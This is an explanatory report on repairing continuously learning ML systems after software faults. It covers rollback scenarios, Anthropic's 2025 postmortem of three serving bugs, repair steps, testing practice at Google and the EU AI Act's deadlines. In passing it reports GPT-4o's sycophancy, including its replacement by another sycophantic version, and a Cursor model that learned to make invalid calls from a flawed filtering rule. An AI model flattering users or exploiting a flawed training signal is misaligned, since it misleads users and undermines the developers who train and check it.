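Keeping some users on the old software shows whether a change has altered the labels. But this requires maintaining two versions of the product and doesn't reveal a fault in logging code that both versions share.

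### Rolling back a model that has learned from a fault

When an ordinary program fails after an update, engineers restore the previous version. A learning system also has weights and stored data, which may still contain the error after the rollback.

In the opening music example, the estimate was stable at 10 with k = 0.8, and a software fault then added 1 to each round of data. Suppose engineers discover the fault after five updates, when the estimate has reached 13.36. The table shows what happens next, depending on what they restore. Later training sets contain only fresh data, except in the third row, where the faulty records from those five rounds make up a fifth of each set.

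| What engineers restore | At once | After 1 update | After 5 updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 13.36 | 12.69 | 11.10 | 10 |
| Weights only | 10 | 11 | 13.36 | 15 |
| Software and weights, with faulty data still in use | 10 | 10.46 | 11.15 | 11.28 |
| Software, weights and training data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Restoring only the weights appears to work best on the first day but gives the worst final result, because the software fault continues to corrupt new training data. Restoring both the software and the weights appears to fix the problem completely at first, but part of the error gradually returns because the model still learns from records made before the repair.

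If engineers repair only the software, the error takes 16 updates to fall below 0.1. With an update every ten minutes, that takes less than three hours, so restoring the weights may not be worth the trouble, but at a hospital that retrained once a year it would take 16 years.

An old checkpoint may not work with current software. If the code now sends an account's age in months instead of days, a model trained on days will load normally but treat every age as a number of days. Teams therefore need to save the matching software and configuration with each checkpoint. Breck and colleagues advise practising rollback during normal operation, so that teams find any problems before an emergency.

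The last clean checkpoint may also be too old to use. On MSN, a policy from before a two-day fault would get less than half as many clicks as an up-to-date one, so the faulty model might still perform better than the old policy. Starting again on clean data can be quicker. In a replay of one day's MSN data, a policy began to outperform the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, which would take about a minute at 1,000 requests a second. At Complex, a smaller site that used the same service and had about 35,000 events a day, 65,000 interactions would have taken nearly two days.

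Engineers also need to test the checkpoint for the fault before they trust it. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic version of GPT-4o with one that also turned out to be sycophantic.

### Three faults outside the weights

Rollback is much simpler when the model hasn't learned from the fault. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving software made its Claude models give worse answers. The company describes them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

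The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go to the same servers, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user.

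The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The third bug came from a code cleanup. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token. In August 2025, they rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. Whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size and whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic rolled back the code and switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

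Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small samples could also miss the first bug, since at a rate of 0.8%, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of including no affected request. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously in production. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack basic unit tests.

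All the repairs were to software, and McAllister mentions no retraining. This makes sense because the bugs affected how the servers ran the models but did not change the weights, so fixing the software was enough to make the models work again.

If the model had been training on its own conversations, the repairs might not have been enough. Answers with stray Thai characters would have entered the logs, and users' complaints about them would have counted against the model even though the servers caused the errors. Any dataset built from those logs would have kept the errors after the servers were fixed. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug from 5 August to 4 September. A model that updated every five hours, as Composer can, would have gone through about 144 versions in that time.

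### Repairing a model that has learned from a fault

If a fault has reached the training data, the order of the repairs matters.

1. **Stop training.** Engineers pause every job that reads the affected data, including other teams' jobs on the register. If they repair the software first, another update may go out in the meantime.
2. **Date the fault.** The software version in the logs shows when the faulty code arrived. Without it, engineers can test saved checkpoints on the affected slice, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Five tests are enough to search 30 checkpoints, as long as the error stays once it has appeared. Complaints are a poor guide to the date. At Anthropic, negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, more than three weeks after the first bug arrived.
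3. **Mark the affected data.** Marking is better than deleting because some records can be repaired. If the raw logs still contain the late clicks, for example, engineers can match them to the right ads and correct the labels. They should exclude the rest by date and software version, never by outcome, since Cursor's model learned to make invalid calls from a rule that discarded one kind of outcome. If this removes a random 30% of one country's examples, counting each remaining example 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times preserves the country's share. Engineers also need to find copies of the data in summaries, fine-tuning sets and reward models.
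4. **Restore a clean checkpoint,** along with software that matches it, and test it for the fault.
5. **Retrain** on the data collected since that checkpoint, without the marked records. The Decision Service recovers from crashes in a similar way, by loading its last checkpoint and replaying events. Its queues keep events for up to seven days, so a fault discovered later requires a longer-lasting store.
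6. **Check later models.** A test for the original symptom should become a permanent part of every release. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so fixing the cause did not fix the next model.

### What teams actually do

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from Breck and colleagues, who interviewed 36 teams at Google. They used a list of 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for a test it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 6, 5, 5 and 1 scores 1. A score of 1 or less suggests possible "serious holes in reliability", and a score above 5 is exceptional.

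No more than 80% of the teams used any one test. The researchers considered the check for training-serving skew perhaps the most important, but it was among the least common, even though such skew had caused production problems for many teams. Canaries were popular, mainly because many teams had release tools that made them easy. One team without such tools tried a canary once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do it again.

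During the interviews, teams also discovered gaps in their testing and monitoring. One team found that the thousand-line file that created its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised that it couldn't tell whether its global service was making poor predictions in a single country. Several assumed that the larger team supplying their data would catch any errors, and several others relied on the engineers of the larger system that used their predictions. But a supplier may not check for what a particular model needs, and a small model's errors can go unnoticed amid a large system's normal variation.

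These results come from one company with unusually good tools, and they are almost a decade old. In 2021, Underwood called the question of who handles problems with model quality "unsolved". Model developers know what a model is meant to do, but once it is stable, its problems often come from stalled pipelines or serving settings, which reliability engineers understand better. The 2025 monitoring study had only seven sessions, too few to show how common its teams' practices are.

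### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. This covers a hiring model that learns from the decisions it influenced. A logging bug unrelated to the model's outputs seems to fall outside this rule, but the article also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

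Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the law. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Suppose a provider documents weekly retraining with accuracy between 90% and 95%, and then an edit to the logging code leads to a version with 80% accuracy. The exemption probably wouldn't cover that version, because it is outside the documented range.

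Neither provision applies yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The new deadline applies to stand-alone systems in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Most music recommenders, advertising models and coding agents are not high-risk under the Act, so these two provisions will not cover them even after those dates.

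### Frozen weights or continuous learning

A company can avoid many of these problems by freezing the weights and releasing a new version every few months. People then use the model the company tested, and a software fault can't affect the weights before the next training run. Faults are also easier to diagnose. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when a model keeps changing, engineers struggle to tell whether a problem comes from the learning algorithm or the surrounding system.

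Freezing a model also has drawbacks. The software around it continues to change, as it did for four years around Google Flu Trends. Breck and colleagues add that if one engineer retrains a model by hand once or twice a year and then leaves, nobody else may be able to repeat the process. A model that keeps learning can also adapt to some changes in the data. When TrackRevenue, an advertising company that used the Decision Service, changed how it collected its click statistics, engineers needed several weeks to reproduce them consistently. Agarwal and colleagues argue that continuous learning helps a model cope with such uncertainty better.

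A model that is constantly updated can still be out of date. Google Play once used a table that nobody had refreshed for six months. The model had adjusted to the old data, and its results declined too gradually to raise an alarm. Refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%.

A company can measure how much it needs frequent updates by giving small groups of users models of different ages. If a month-old model does nearly as well as a new one, rapid updates bring little benefit and leave less time to catch a fault between versions. If a day-old model does badly, as on MSN, the company needs frequent updates and has to pay for the logging, monitoring and rollback that make them safe.

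A model's design also affects how often it needs updating. Zinkevich notes that some models for What's Hot, a feed of popular posts on Google Plus, used the general characteristics of posts as inputs, but not the identity of individual posts. These models could handle posts they had never seen, so Google could update them infrequently. Models that learned about individual posts needed much more frequent updates.
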